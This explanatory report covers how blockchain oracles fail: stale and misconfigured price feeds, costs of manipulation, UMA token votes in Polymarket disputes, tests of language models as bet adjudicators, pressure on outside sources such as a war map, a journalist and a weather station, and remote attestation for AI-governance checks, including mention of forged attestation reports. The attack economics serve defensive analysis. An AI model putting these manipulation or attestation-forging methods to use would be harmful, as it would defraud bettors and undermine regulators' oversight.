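On Black Thursday in March 2020, the Ethereum network became so congested that the reporters serving MakerDAO, the lending system that issues DAI, could not post new prices. According to *SoK*, the reported price jumped when the updates finally arrived, setting off sudden, massive liquidations that MakerDAO's auctions could not handle properly. The feed had become false without anyone lying or tampering with it, because its prices were out of date.

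A stale report is hard to catch because it can pass every check on its origin and format. A contract can reject reports older than an hour, for example, but if the feed stalls during a panic, the contract then has no price when closing bad loans is most urgent.

People can also connect a contract to the wrong feed, or connect it to the right feed incorrectly. *SoK* cites a ranking of human errors that rates configuring an oracle system, a complicated and non-routine task, as more error-prone than typing in data or reading off an exchange rate. Suppose a token is worth 1.1 ether and ether trades at $2,000, so the token is worth $2,200. If a programmer uses a feed that quotes the token in ether but treats the figure as dollars, the contract will value the token at $1.10. Nearly every loan secured on the token will immediately fail the collateral test, and outsiders can take each $2,200 token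 by repaying about a dollar of debt.

The feed in this example is accurate and its signatures are valid. Hiring more reporters wouldn't help, since each would correctly report 1.1. A person reviewing the first few liquidations would probably notice the problem, but the contract executes them without review. Hu and Ruan warn that on open platforms where transactions are irreversible, even a small bug or economic misconfiguration can immediately cause a large loss.

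### How much manipulation has cost

By one widely repeated count, lending platforms and similar services lost over $400 million to 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) takes the figure from an earlier source. The average is about $10 million an attack, but if the total includes Mango's $110 million, that attack accounts for roughly a quarter of it and the other 40 average a little over $7 million.

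The figure is four years old and covers only deliberate manipulation. It excludes Compound's liquidations and MakerDAO's stale prices, so it understates the losses bad price reports can cause. Hu and Ruan, whose survey covers research up to June 2026, still rank attackers who target applications as the most active and financially damaging kind in recent years. Their category also includes people who exploit ordinary coding errors, so the ranking does not show whether losses from false prices have grown or shrunk since 2022.

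### Averaging over time

The commonest defence for a single price source is a time-weighted average. The source keeps a running total C of the price multiplied by the time it lasted, and the contract computes

average = (C₁ − C₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

over a window from t₀ to t₁. If a price stands at $100 for 29 minutes and somebody pushes it to $400 for one minute, the 30-minute average is $110. With a five-minute window it would be $160. A long window also forces a manipulator to hold the price up for longer, while other traders profit by selling at the false price.

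Averaging the price over 30 minutes protects depositors from a false rise, but the average also lags behind real changes. Suppose the price of an asset falls from $100 to $50 and stays there. Ten minutes later, the average is still about $83. A contract with a 150% ratio will lend $55 against an asset now worth $50, so a borrower can profit by taking the loan and never repaying it, leaving depositors with the loss.

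Park and colleagues blame too short a window for the manipulation of another lending platform, Inverse Finance, in April 2022. They also cite research showing that even with a long window, manipulators can lower their costs by colluding with miners, who at the time chose which transactions went into each block.

The type of average also matters. Uniswap's third version lets users compute a geometric mean, which multiplies prices together instead of adding them. If the true price is $100, one minute at a false price of $400 raises the 30-minute geometric mean to only about $105. But one minute at a false price of $10 lowers it to about $93, while the ordinary average would fall only to $97. A designer choosing between the two averages has to guess whether false spikes or false crashes are more dangerous.

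### Delays and caps

Another option is to hold each report for a while so that people can dispute and correct it before the contract acts on it. *SoK* describes an oracle called Tellor that held data for 24 hours, and for up to seven more days if somebody disputed them. Voters often settle such disputes. Some other systems only expel a dishonest reporter afterwards, which doesn't help people who have already lost money.

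A day's delay may be acceptable for an election result, but it is dangerous for a loan secured on an asset that can fall by more than 10% in a day, as ether did during the Compound episode. Someone who knew the price had fallen could still borrow against the previous day's higher price.

A cap acts faster. It rejects any report too far from a reference price, as Compound's 20% band does, but it cannot distinguish a false jump from a real crash. A 5% cap around the previous day's price would have stopped the DAI liquidations, but it would also have rejected the true prices of Bitcoin and ether that day. The designer must also choose whether, after a rejection, the contract keeps the old price, which recreates MakerDAO's problem, or stops, which prevents anyone from liquidating loans that are really failing.

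### The median of several reporters

Synthetix, a trading platform, once took the mean of two price feeds. When one feed showed 1,000 times the real price, the mean was about 500 times the real price. *SoK* attributes the false figure to an attacker and puts the loss at several million dollars.

The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is much harder to shift than the mean. Suppose three reporters send 100, 101 and 102, and two send a false price of 500. The mean is about 261, but the median is 102, and it would still be 102 if both false reports were 5,000,000.

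If one more reporter turns dishonest and sends 500 instead of 102, the reports are 100, 101, 500, 500 and 500, and the median is 500. With 2m + 1 reporters, the median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as no more than m reports are false. If more than m are false, the dishonest reporters can set the median, and a user who sees only the final figure can't tell that this has happened.

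Taking the median also doesn't help when the reporters are honest but the market price is abnormal. If five reporters had all read DAI's price from Coinbase at the peak, each would have sent 1.30, and the median would have been 1.30. The number of reporters can be misleading if their sources only seem independent. Reporters also expect to be paid, and Park and colleagues note that minor coins attract few operators at Chainlink, a large oracle service that relies on medians. Minor coins tend to trade in thin markets, so the prices that are easiest to move may also have the fewest reporters.

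Park and colleagues propose a different way of combining sources, which can reveal disagreement that would be lost in a single combined price. Their algorithm learns a plausible price range for each of K sources, assumes that an attacker controls at most β of the sources, and keeps only the prices that fall within at least K − β of the ranges. With three sources, β = 1 and ranges of 98–102, 99–103 and 390–410, it returns 99–102. If too few ranges overlap, it returns nothing, which serves as a warning. On price data from the Inverse Finance incident, it gave this warning after the manipulation began.

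The guarantee still depends on β. If an attacker controls two of the three sources and makes them agree, the algorithm will return the attacker's range. The programmers of a lending contract must also decide in advance what it will do about the loans it already holds if it receives an empty answer.

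## What happens when voters or AI systems decide what is true?

Some contracts depend on a price feed, which reports numbers that software can read from a market. Others depend on facts that require judgment, such as whether two governments have reached an agreement. These contracts need an adjudicator, which is a person, group or AI system that decides a disputed fact for an enforcer.

Polymarket, a blockchain platform where people bet on elections, sports, wars and much else, has a long record of such decisions. A Yes share in a bet pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a No share does the reverse. Smart contracts hold the money and pay the winners once they receive the outcome. For many bets, the outcome comes from UMA, an oracle service whose token holders vote on contested answers.

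### From a posted answer to a vote

UMA is an "optimistic" oracle, meaning it accepts an answer unless someone objects. The steps below follow UMA's documentation except where another source is named.

1. **Request.** Someone posts a question with instructions for answering it, a reward, the size of the deposit and the length of the challenge period.
2. **Proposal.** Someone else posts an answer with the deposit. In March 2025 anyone could do this on Polymarket for $750, according to Cryptonewz (2025).
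3. **Waiting.** The challenge period can last from two hours to two days, as Kota describes it. Fortune (2024) gave two hours for Polymarket. If nobody objects, the answer stands, and the proposer collects the reward and gets the deposit back.
4. **Challenge.** Anyone who disagrees can put up a deposit too. Polymarket users can challenge an answer twice before the question goes to a vote, according to The Defiant.
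5. **Vote.** People who have staked UMA tokens, meaning that they have locked them up as a deposit, send in secret votes over 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it, and an answer needs 65% of all staked tokens to win. With the wait for a new round, Kota puts the whole process at 48 to 96 hours.
6. **Payment.** Whoever was wrong about the proposal forfeits a deposit, and part of it can go to the other side. Stakers who voted against the majority, or didn't vote, lose some tokens to those who voted with it.

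Few answers reach a vote. Kota puts the disputed share at about 1.5%, while UMA's documentation implies 0.2%. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed entries among the 140,582 they downloaded from Polymarket in October 2025, or 0.4%. The three figures probably cover different periods and kinds of question. A low dispute rate is encouraging only if people check the answers, because a false answer to an obscure question stands if nobody looks at it within two hours.

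Many disputes are about simple mistakes. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the challenges it studied involved answers proposed too early. But the number of disputes is rising. The Defiant reported that partway through 2026, Polymarket had already logged more than 1,150 disputed markets, more than in all of 2025.

### The cost of corrupting a vote

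UMA's designers don't claim that the vote is incorruptible. According to UMA's older documentation, anyone can corrupt an oracle on a blockchain "for a price", so the design has to keep that price above the possible profit. Liu and colleagues state the condition for a single bet. Let W be the value of the tokens staked on the vote, α the share needed to control the result, and π the most that cheaters could gain from a false answer. Cheating doesn't pay if

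α × W ≥ π.

With α = 0.65, a bet on which cheaters could gain $10 million needs about $15.4 million in staked tokens.

This condition assumes that cheaters lose all the tokens they vote with. UMA has no such penalty. It takes tokens from the minority, so cheaters who win the vote keep their own tokens and receive some of the honest voters'. The deterrent is supposed to come from the token's price. Stakers have to wait a week to withdraw, and UMA expects a corrupt vote to make the price fall significantly in that week. If the price falls by a fraction δ, the condition becomes

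δ × α × W ≥ π,

so a 20% fall gives only a fifth of the protection.

Reports about one Polymarket dispute in March 2025 allow a rough test. They attributed about a quarter of the votes to one holder, and Traders Union's *Polymarket traders seek refund after UMA whale swayed $500 billion Ukraine-U.S. mineral* valued that holder's tokens at over $7 million. The tokens behind all the votes would then have been worth about $28 million, and those behind 65% of the votes about $18 million. If the token's price had halved after a corrupt vote, the cheaters would have lost about $9 million.

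Some disputed bets are much larger than that. The Defiant mentions one from 2025 with $237 million in trading, and *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes another. Trading volume counts a share every time it changes hands, so less money than this is at stake when a bet closes. But even a tenth of these volumes would be $24 million and $35 million, and the condition fails for both bets at those amounts.

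A bet that fails the condition is vulnerable, but attacking it still takes some effort because cheaters have to find people who will sell them many shares in the losing answer cheaply, and then assemble the votes. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2026), in *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets*, add that each successful attack could make the next one cheaper by lowering the token's price.

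The same tokens also protect many bets at once. Suppose controlling the vote takes $13 million in tokens, and cheaters could gain $6 million from each of three bets. Each bet is safe by itself, but cheaters who corrupted all three would gain $18 million and risk only $13 million. Liu and colleagues propose a rule that stops the same stake from being counted more than once and postpones some bets when there isn't enough stake to cover them all.

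They also propose a penalty for false votes. Winners would get their money after the vote, but voters' tokens would stay locked while anyone who thought the result was false could pay to appeal. A higher authority could then take tokens from people who had voted for a false answer and use them to compensate bettors who had wrongly lost. In simulations based on Polymarket and UMA records, 99% of accepted bets needed no more than about $120 each in voter rewards under baseline assumptions. The security proof assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result and that the higher authority always judges correctly. Users would therefore still have to trust an adjudicator, but they would need one less often.

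### Why voters may follow the expected majority

UMA's payments depend on agreement with other voters. Suppose a voter gains a for siding with the majority and loses b for opposing it, and thinks there is a probability x that the majority will choose the false answer. The expected payoffs are

true answer: (1 − x) × a − x × b

false answer: x × a − (1 − x) × b.

The false answer pays better whenever x is above one half, no matter how sure the voter is of the facts. Abstaining doesn't help, because UMA also penalizes people who don't vote.

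Usually this works well enough, because the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on without talking. Economists call such an answer a Schelling point. The method works less well when the evidence is unclear, or when voters expect someone with a lot of tokens to back the false answer. UMA keeps votes secret to prevent copying, but a large holder can still announce a vote, and others can still guess it. Checking the facts can also take more work than guessing what everyone else will say, and Liu and colleagues point out that on a difficult question the rewards may not cover the effort of checking.

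*ASTRAEA* (Adler, Berryhill and colleagues, 2018) describes an early alternative, an oracle in which voters put down a deposit before a random draw assigns them a question. Suppose there are 20 equally popular questions and an attacker has 5% of all the money staked. If voters could choose their questions, the attacker could put everything on one and narrowly outvote everyone else there. With random assignment, the attacker gets about 5% of the votes on each question. The analysis assumes that voters form their beliefs independently, which is doubtful if they all read the same news report.

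### Who holds the votes

In October 2025, the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, according to Rahman and colleagues. The top 13 had more than 65%, enough to decide any question.

Newer figures are similar. A Wall Street Journal analysis from May 2026 found that the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. Over the previous three years, nine wallets cast roughly half of all the UMA votes used to settle Polymarket bets, according to Outlook Money. One person can use several wallets, in which case these counts understate the concentration.

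The Journal also linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the result. This doesn't prove that anyone voted dishonestly, but it is a conflict of interest that a court would not normally allow in a judge. The true share could be higher, since a voter can bet from an account that nobody has linked to the voting wallet. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported in July 2026 on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation.

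### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025 Polymarket had a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Trading reached about $7 million. According to Coinlive's *Polymarket Under Scrutiny for $7M Trump-Ukraine Deal Bet*, the rules required official confirmation from both governments. Someone proposed Yes as the answer before there was an agreement. Polymarket published a clarification that it was too early to settle the bet, and someone challenged the answer, which sent it to UMA's voters. They chose Yes, and Polymarket finalized the result on 25 March.

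The deadline was still six days away, so No would have been premature as well. The right decision was to wait.

CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* relays an allegation by the news service Wu Blockchain that one large holder used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes. Winning required 65%, so other holders must have voted Yes too. They may have misread the evidence, bet on Yes, or expected Yes to win and wanted to avoid the penalty. Rahman and colleagues cite this dispute as an example of the last problem, voters' fear of opposing a large holder.

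Polymarket admitted that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification, but it refused refunds because "this wasn't a market failure", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. A team member called the situation unprecedented and said Polymarket was working with UMA to prevent a repeat.

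Polymarket was right in a narrow sense. Someone proposed an answer, someone challenged it, the token holders voted, and the contract paid the side they chose. In the earlier notation, r was "Yes" and S(r) was the payment to holders of Yes shares. Liu and colleagues explain that this defence is always available because, when the vote is final, the winning answer is correct by definition and the losers have no independent standard to appeal to.

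There is little evidence about who profited. Everyone who held Yes shares at the end gained at the expense of those who held No. The allegation against the large holder concerns votes, so proving a profit would require linking the voting wallets to Yes shares. Cheating could also have lowered the price of the holder's tokens. If they were worth $7 million, a 10% fall would have cost the holder $700,000, and cheating would have been profitable only if the bet gained more than that.

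### AI systems as adjudicators

Researchers have tested whether AI could replace or assist the voters, because a language model has no shares in the outcome and can produce an answer in seconds.

Kota tested three models on 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market whose own staff settle its bets. Kota used only bets that closed in May 2025 or later, to reduce the chance that the answers were in the models' training data. Kota gave each model the same search results, up to ten sources per question, and compared its answers with Kalshi's. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the results tables.

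Individually, the models scored between 81.2% and 82.4%. A vote weighted by each model's confidence scored 83.4%. If three models were each right 82% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. But these models tended to fail on the same questions, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. The same problem arises when price reporters all read one exchange.

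When Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and reconsider, accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota blames persuasive errors, in which a confident but mistaken model leads another to abandon a correct answer, but the detailed results don't support this as the main cause. The models changed only 88 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Working backwards from the final scores puts their accuracy before the discussion at about 75–76%, already well below their scores when tested alone.

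Agreement between models was a more useful signal. When all three gave the same answer, they were right 88.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they split. When they agreed with high average confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota suggests settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people. However, Kota chose the cut-off for high confidence using the same questions, so it needs a test on new ones. By Kota's figures, all three models also agreed on about 114 of the roughly 203 questions that the majority vote got wrong.

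Besides persuasion, Kota identifies four kinds of failure:

- **Missing evidence.** One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered No.
- **Confusion about time.** Asked if the S&P 500 share index had passed 6,699.99, the models had only old forecasts to read. They took the lack of later data as a sign that it hadn't.
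- **Invention.** A question asked whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. One model decided that it was about a performer named Star.
- **Shared bias.** All three models refused to accept that a budget bill had cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Kota considers them too cautious, but this could equally count as missing evidence.

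Wen and colleagues tested harder cases, 259 Polymarket bets that users had disputed. They asked five models with web search to settle each bet three times and took each model's majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the official result in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 88.0%. Two OpenAI models matched it in 78.4% and 71.4%.

These percentages measure how often the models agreed with UMA, not how often they were right. A model that reached the correct conclusion on a case like the minerals market would be scored as wrong. Wen and colleagues also relied on instructions to keep the models from using information published after the decision, whereas Kota filtered the sources by date. A model in Wen and colleagues' study could therefore have copied the result from a news story. Some of the 259 may also never have gone to a vote, because Polymarket can settle a bet on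 a second proposal if no one challenges it.

The models were poor at predicting from a bet's rules whether it would be disputed. On a balanced set of 1,098 bets, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So an operator couldn't use these models to pick out the bets that would be disputed and send only those to human judges.

UMA has its own model, OOTruthBot, which costs about half a cent per question. Kota reports its accuracy as about 90% in one place and 78% in another. The model can answer "too early", which would have been the right response in the minerals case.

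### What an AI adjudicator still depends on

All these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores don't show how accurate AI adjudicators can become. A stronger model would probably not have misread the Taylor Swift question. If it could run its own searches, it might also have found out about Glen Powell, but only because someone had published a true report.

Caldarelli made this argument in 2025, concluding that AI "does not remove the need for trust; it redistributes it". He accepted that AI can improve oracles by flagging abnormal prices, detecting when supposedly independent reporters move together, favouring sources with a good record, and extracting facts from documents. In one prototype he cites, a learning system detected 92% of fraudulent reports and wrongly rejected 4% of good ones, compared with 78% and 12% for an ordinary oracle. But a model that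 flags an abnormal price can't determine by itself whether the price is false, and a model that summarizes a false document will produce a false summary.

Some of that trust goes to whoever runs the model. The same model can give different answers to the same question, so a blockchain's nodes can't run it themselves, and whoever runs it for them becomes another oracle. Remote attestation could confirm only which model that operator ran. Someone also has to choose the model, write its instructions, decide where it may search and replace it when it becomes outdated. Each of these choices can change a verdict, and so can badly worded questions and pressure on the journalists and officials whose statements the model reads.

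The cost-of-corruption condition applies here too. A model has no tokens to lose, so the cost of getting a false verdict is whatever a cheater must spend to influence the operator or plant convincing evidence. If the model is publicly available, the cheater can test fabricated evidence on a private copy until the copy accepts it. Caldarelli describes a plan by Supra, an oracle company, to make operators put up a deposit that they forfeit if their models give incorrect answers. Someone then has to establish that an answer was incorrect. When Supra's models can't agree, the question can go to human arbiters or a vote.

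## Who comes under pressure when an outside source settles the outcome?

Whether token holders or an AI model settle a bet, they mostly rely on something someone else has published, such as a map, a news report or a temperature reading. The publisher may have no connection with the bet and may not know about it. Between November 2025 and April 2026, bets on Polymarket drew three such publishers into disputes. In all three cases, the smart contracts and the oracle process worked as designed, and the problem was the source they relied on.

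### The map of Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes a daily map of the fighting in Ukraine. Polymarket used the map to settle bets on which places Russia would capture. By mid-November 2025 the platform had nearly 100 active bets on the war, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025).

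One of them was on whether Russia would capture a road junction in the eastern town of Myrnohrad by the end of 15 November. Under the rules in Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15* (2025), Yes would win if ISW's map showed any part of the junction in red before the deadline, even if Russia later lost the junction.

Most traders thought a capture was very unlikely. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* mentions possible profits of up to 33,000%, which implies that some people could buy Yes shares for about 0.3 cents each. Then the junction turned red on the map, and Polymarket paid the holders of Yes shares. The red was gone by the next morning, and Russia had not taken the town.

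The exact timing is unclear. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the supposed capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington, but ISW dates the edit to the following night.

ISW acknowledged an "unauthorized and unapproved" edit to its map in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (17 November 2025). It said the edit was removed before the next day's work began, and it apologized to readers. The statement did not mention betting. It explained that analysts revise the map throughout the day and that the map doesn't show the battlefield in real time. ISW now puts a note on the map while analysts are editing and replaces it with another once the day's changes are final.

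The notes can prevent a repeat only if the people who write the bets wait for the final version of the map. The Myrnohrad rule accepted red shading at any moment, so even a working draft counted as a finding. The rule also excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map", and anyone applying that clause the next morning could reasonably have rejected Yes. But nobody can tell that an error is temporary until it has been corrected, and Polymarket paid out before the correction.

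The edit is better established than who made it or why. Responsible Statecraft reports that ISW removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and that an unnamed source said ISW had fired the researcher. ISW did not confirm the firing. Militarnyi's *In November, an ISW Analyst Manipulated the Situation in Myrnohrad* blames an employee but says it is unknown whether the edit was directly related to the betting. Neither outlet shows that the editor held shares or took money from someone who did, though the timing is suspicious. Bettors also complained about a railway in Kupiansk, which ISW's map had shown under Russian control in October when rival maps did not. But front lines are hard to establish, and people who lose bets have a motive to suspect fraud.

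The sums were modest. Polymarket's listing shows $289,000 in trading by 576 traders. Responsible Statecraft reports $1.3 million in trading, which probably also covers similar bets with other deadlines.

ISW told 404 Media that it "emphatically" did not consent to this use of its maps. In January 2026 it revised its *Fair Use and Attribution Policy* (2026), which now forbids relying on its materials for "transactional activities", including speculative markets. The bet's rules had named a map by the Ukrainian project DeepState as a fallback. DeepState also objected to this kind of use that November, after a separate tool called Polyglobe displayed its map alongside Polymarket bets. Polyglobe's makers apologized and removed the map. Stopping people from using a map to settle a bet is harder, since they only have to look at a public web page.

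### The missile near Beit Shemesh

On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the Times of Israel's military correspondent, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and that nobody was hurt. Polymarket users were betting on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles did not count, even if their debris caused damage, so a report that only debris had fallen would have helped people who had bet No.

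In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) writes that the first email arrived the same day and politely asked him to correct the report or explain why it was right. Other strangers soon asked for the same change, and someone circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree to it. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to make the change.

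On 15 March a man using the name Haim began sending Fabian threats. He wrote that if Fabian made the bettors lose $900,000, they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. Haim also offered him money, described Fabian's family and neighbourhood, and counted down the minutes he had left to change the story. Fabian went to the police, left the report as it was, and published an account of the threats on 16 March.

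Reports of the market's size differ widely. Fabian gives more than $14 million for bets on 10 March, and CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* gives $23.1 million. The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) reports that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and that bettors added another $7 million while token holders debated the result. The Post's figures are the most useful here because they separate the money staked before the dispute from the money added after it began. The larger totals may count shares each time they changed hands.

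By the Post's figures, the amount at stake grew about 36-fold after the missile landed. Traders who joined after that were betting on how UMA's voters would read the evidence, which included Fabian's short report. One trader stood to win $1.6 million if the answer was Yes, and two others about $400,000 each if it was No.

The bettors who wrote politely may have believed they were right. Fabian relied on footage of a large explosion and verbal confirmation from the Israeli military. But a bettor had pointed out that the military's daily report didn't mention a strike, and when the Post asked for more information, a spokesperson had none. Newspapers ought to welcome corrections from readers, so Fabian had no obvious reason to treat the first emails as an attempt to influence a payout.

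Fabian told the Post that he had thought about giving in, since the detail "doesn't really matter", but expected the bettors to come back with more demands. He told CTech that he never considered giving in. In both interviews he recalled thinking that the detail was minor. Hardly any of his readers cared whether a warhead or debris had landed in a forest, so changing a few words would have done him little harm and would have been worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to somebody else. He worried that other journalists might accept such an offer.

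Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts involved and promised to pass their details to the authorities. It did not answer the Times of Israel's question about whether it could prevent similar interference. Fabian told CTech that the threats had stopped and that the police knew who had sent them. The bet was still open on 16 March.

### The temperature in Paris

Polymarket settled bets on each day's highest temperature in Paris with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service. Its readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On 15 April the temperature had fallen to 16.9°C from a late-afternoon high of 18.8°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.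 No other station in the area recorded the jump, according to an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps cited in NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

A daily maximum is especially sensitive to short errors because a single reading can set it. If a sensor reads 5°C too high for half an hour, the day's average rises by only about 0.1°C. The Myrnohrad bet had a similar weakness, because a brief spell of red shading on the map was enough to trigger a payout before anyone corrected it.

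Traders bet about $1.4 million in total on the two days, with more than double the usual amount on each. On 15 April one trader staked $119 against 18°C being the day's high and made a profit of $21,398. Those odds imply that other traders saw about a half-percent chance of the high not being 18°C. For 6 April, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* reports winnings of $14,000, while *France probes potential weather data scam linked to Polymarket* puts one user's profit at almost €30,000.

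Members of Infoclimat, an association of French weather enthusiasts, flagged both spikes to Météo-France. Ruben Hallali also flagged them. His company certifies weather insurance that pays out automatically, as Fizzy did for flight delays, and he was already watching the station for his clients at the airport. He pointed out that pilots and air traffic controllers use its readings for takeoffs and landings, so a false reading could endanger people who know nothing about the bet.

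Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data-processing system. It told DL News that the complaint was based on both the data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". On 19 April Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport, Le Bourget. According to Mealha, Polymarket did not cancel the settled contracts or refund anyone. It still seems to rely on a single station, although a comparison with neighbouring stations would have exposed the jump on 15 April.

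In late April 2026 the police were still investigating, and nobody had confirmed what caused the abnormal readings. The readings, the winning bets and the complaint are documented. Météo-France alleges tampering, and a link between any tampering and the winning traders is only suspected. The trader who won on 15 April later deleted their account, which adds to the suspicion but doesn't prove a link.

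### An oracle's duties without an oracle's terms

| | Myrnohrad map | Missile report | Paris temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purpose of the source | Public analysis of the war | News | Airport safety and forecasting |
| Agreed to settle bets? | No; objected publicly and later forbade it | No; Fabian didn't know about the bet | No agreement reported |
| Money | $289,000 traded (Polymarket); $1.3 million (Responsible Statecraft) | $200,000, then another $7 million (The Washington Post) | About $1.4 million over two days |
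| Who noticed | Bettors and journalists | Fabian | Weather enthusiasts, bettors and an insurance specialist |
| Payouts | Made; no reversal reported | Bet still open on 16 March 2026 | Made; no refunds |
| Interference | Edit established; motive unknown | Threats established; report unchanged | Alleged; under investigation in April 2026 |

Corrupting a source, like corrupting a vote, should cost more than cheaters could gain, but nobody had applied that test to these three sources. Unlike UMA's voters, Fabian had no deposit or fee, and he did not know how much money depended on his report. His protection did not increase as the bet grew from $200,000 to about $7.2 million.

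Asking the sources for consent would have given them a chance to refuse, or to prepare by limiting who could edit the map, warning staff to expect bettors to approach them, or asking for a delay before payment. It would not have made the thermometer more accurate or Fabian's report more certain.

The people who noticed the problems were losing bettors, reporters, hobbyists, a businessman with other clients to protect, and the victim. None of them worked for the enforcer. The contracts could not distinguish an authorized map edit from an unauthorized one, or an ordinary evening's reading from a faulty one.

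### Inspectors and test laboratories

Suppose a regulator connects a hardware gate to a safety test, so that a company's chips stop if its model scores 50 or more for dangerous abilities. The technician who marks one doubtful answer may then decide whether the score is 49 or 50. That one point would be a minor detail in an ordinary report, but here it could halt an expensive training run.

If an official had to consider the score before acting, the company could take its objections to the official. When the penalty is automatic, the company has less to gain from arguing afterwards and more to gain from influencing the laboratory beforehand. Inspectors, and employees who report accidents, may face similar pressure if their reports trigger a penalty. The betting cases make this plausible, but none of them involves an AI laboratory or inspector.

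The closest match in AI oversight would be a source that never agreed to settle outcomes. Researchers might keep a public list of AI accidents so that others can learn from them. If a government then imposed an automatic fine for each new entry, the researchers would be in ISW's position. Companies would have a reason to dispute every entry, and the researchers might become reluctant to add any.

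The comparison is weak in several places. Polymarket's users act under invented names, and anyone can buy a stake after the event. A regulated company has a known address and could lose its licence, and if somebody threatens its inspector, the police have only a few suspects to investigate. Bettors can sometimes be traced too. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Charge Army Soldier for Prediction Markets Insider Trading* (2026) describes US charges brought in April 2026 and notes that regulators can see activity on a blockchain. Inspectors also know what job they have accepted, and a government can give them legal protection and colleagues to share the decision. The cases also don't show how often pressure works. Fabian resisted it, and nobody has established that a bettor was responsible for the map edit or the temperature spikes.

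But some of the differences make AI oversight look harder. A company may deal with the same inspectors for years, and it can lawfully press them by disputing their methods or offering them jobs. Where auditors depend on fees from the firms they audit, it can also take its business elsewhere. Fabian could show Haim's messages to the police, but a hint about next year's contract would give an inspector nothing to show them. If the regulated party is a government, as in the proposed treaties on AI chips, it may not have much to fear from the police. Anonymous bettors could also become a source of pressure again if a platform like Polymarket offered bets on the test results.

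## What does remote attestation prove, and what have attacks on it shown?

In remote attestation, a chip produces a signed report on its own software, so a regulator wouldn't have to take a technician's word for what a company is running. Part of the appeal is that threats and job offers can't influence a chip as they might a technician. But someone has custody of the chip, and in the autumn of 2025, researchers showed that a person with physical access to a current server could forge these reports with equipment costing less than $1,000.

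### From the factory to the signed report

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets different parties run a chip, secure it, and control the data on it, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains. For example, Microsoft might run a server while Intel secures the processor and a customer controls the data. Attestation lets the customer, or any other party, check this arrangement remotely.

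Suppose a regulator allows a company to offer a chatbot only with an approved safety filter. The check would roughly follow the process described in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026).

1. **Manufacture.** The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. The chip's key for signing reports comes from this secret, and the manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
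2. **Start-up.** The chip fingerprints each piece of software as it loads. If H is the fingerprint function and xᵢ is the i-th piece, the chip updates its record to mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, xᵢ). The final value is the measurement, so it depends on the loading order as well as on the software.
3. **Request.** The regulator sends a new random number, which the chip has to include in its report. Otherwise the company could send an old report again.
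4. **Report.** The chip signs the measurement, the random number, and details of its hardware and firmware.
5. **Check.** The regulator verifies the signature, traces the certificates back to the manufacturer, and compares the measurement with that of the approved software. The regulator also rejects firmware versions with known flaws.

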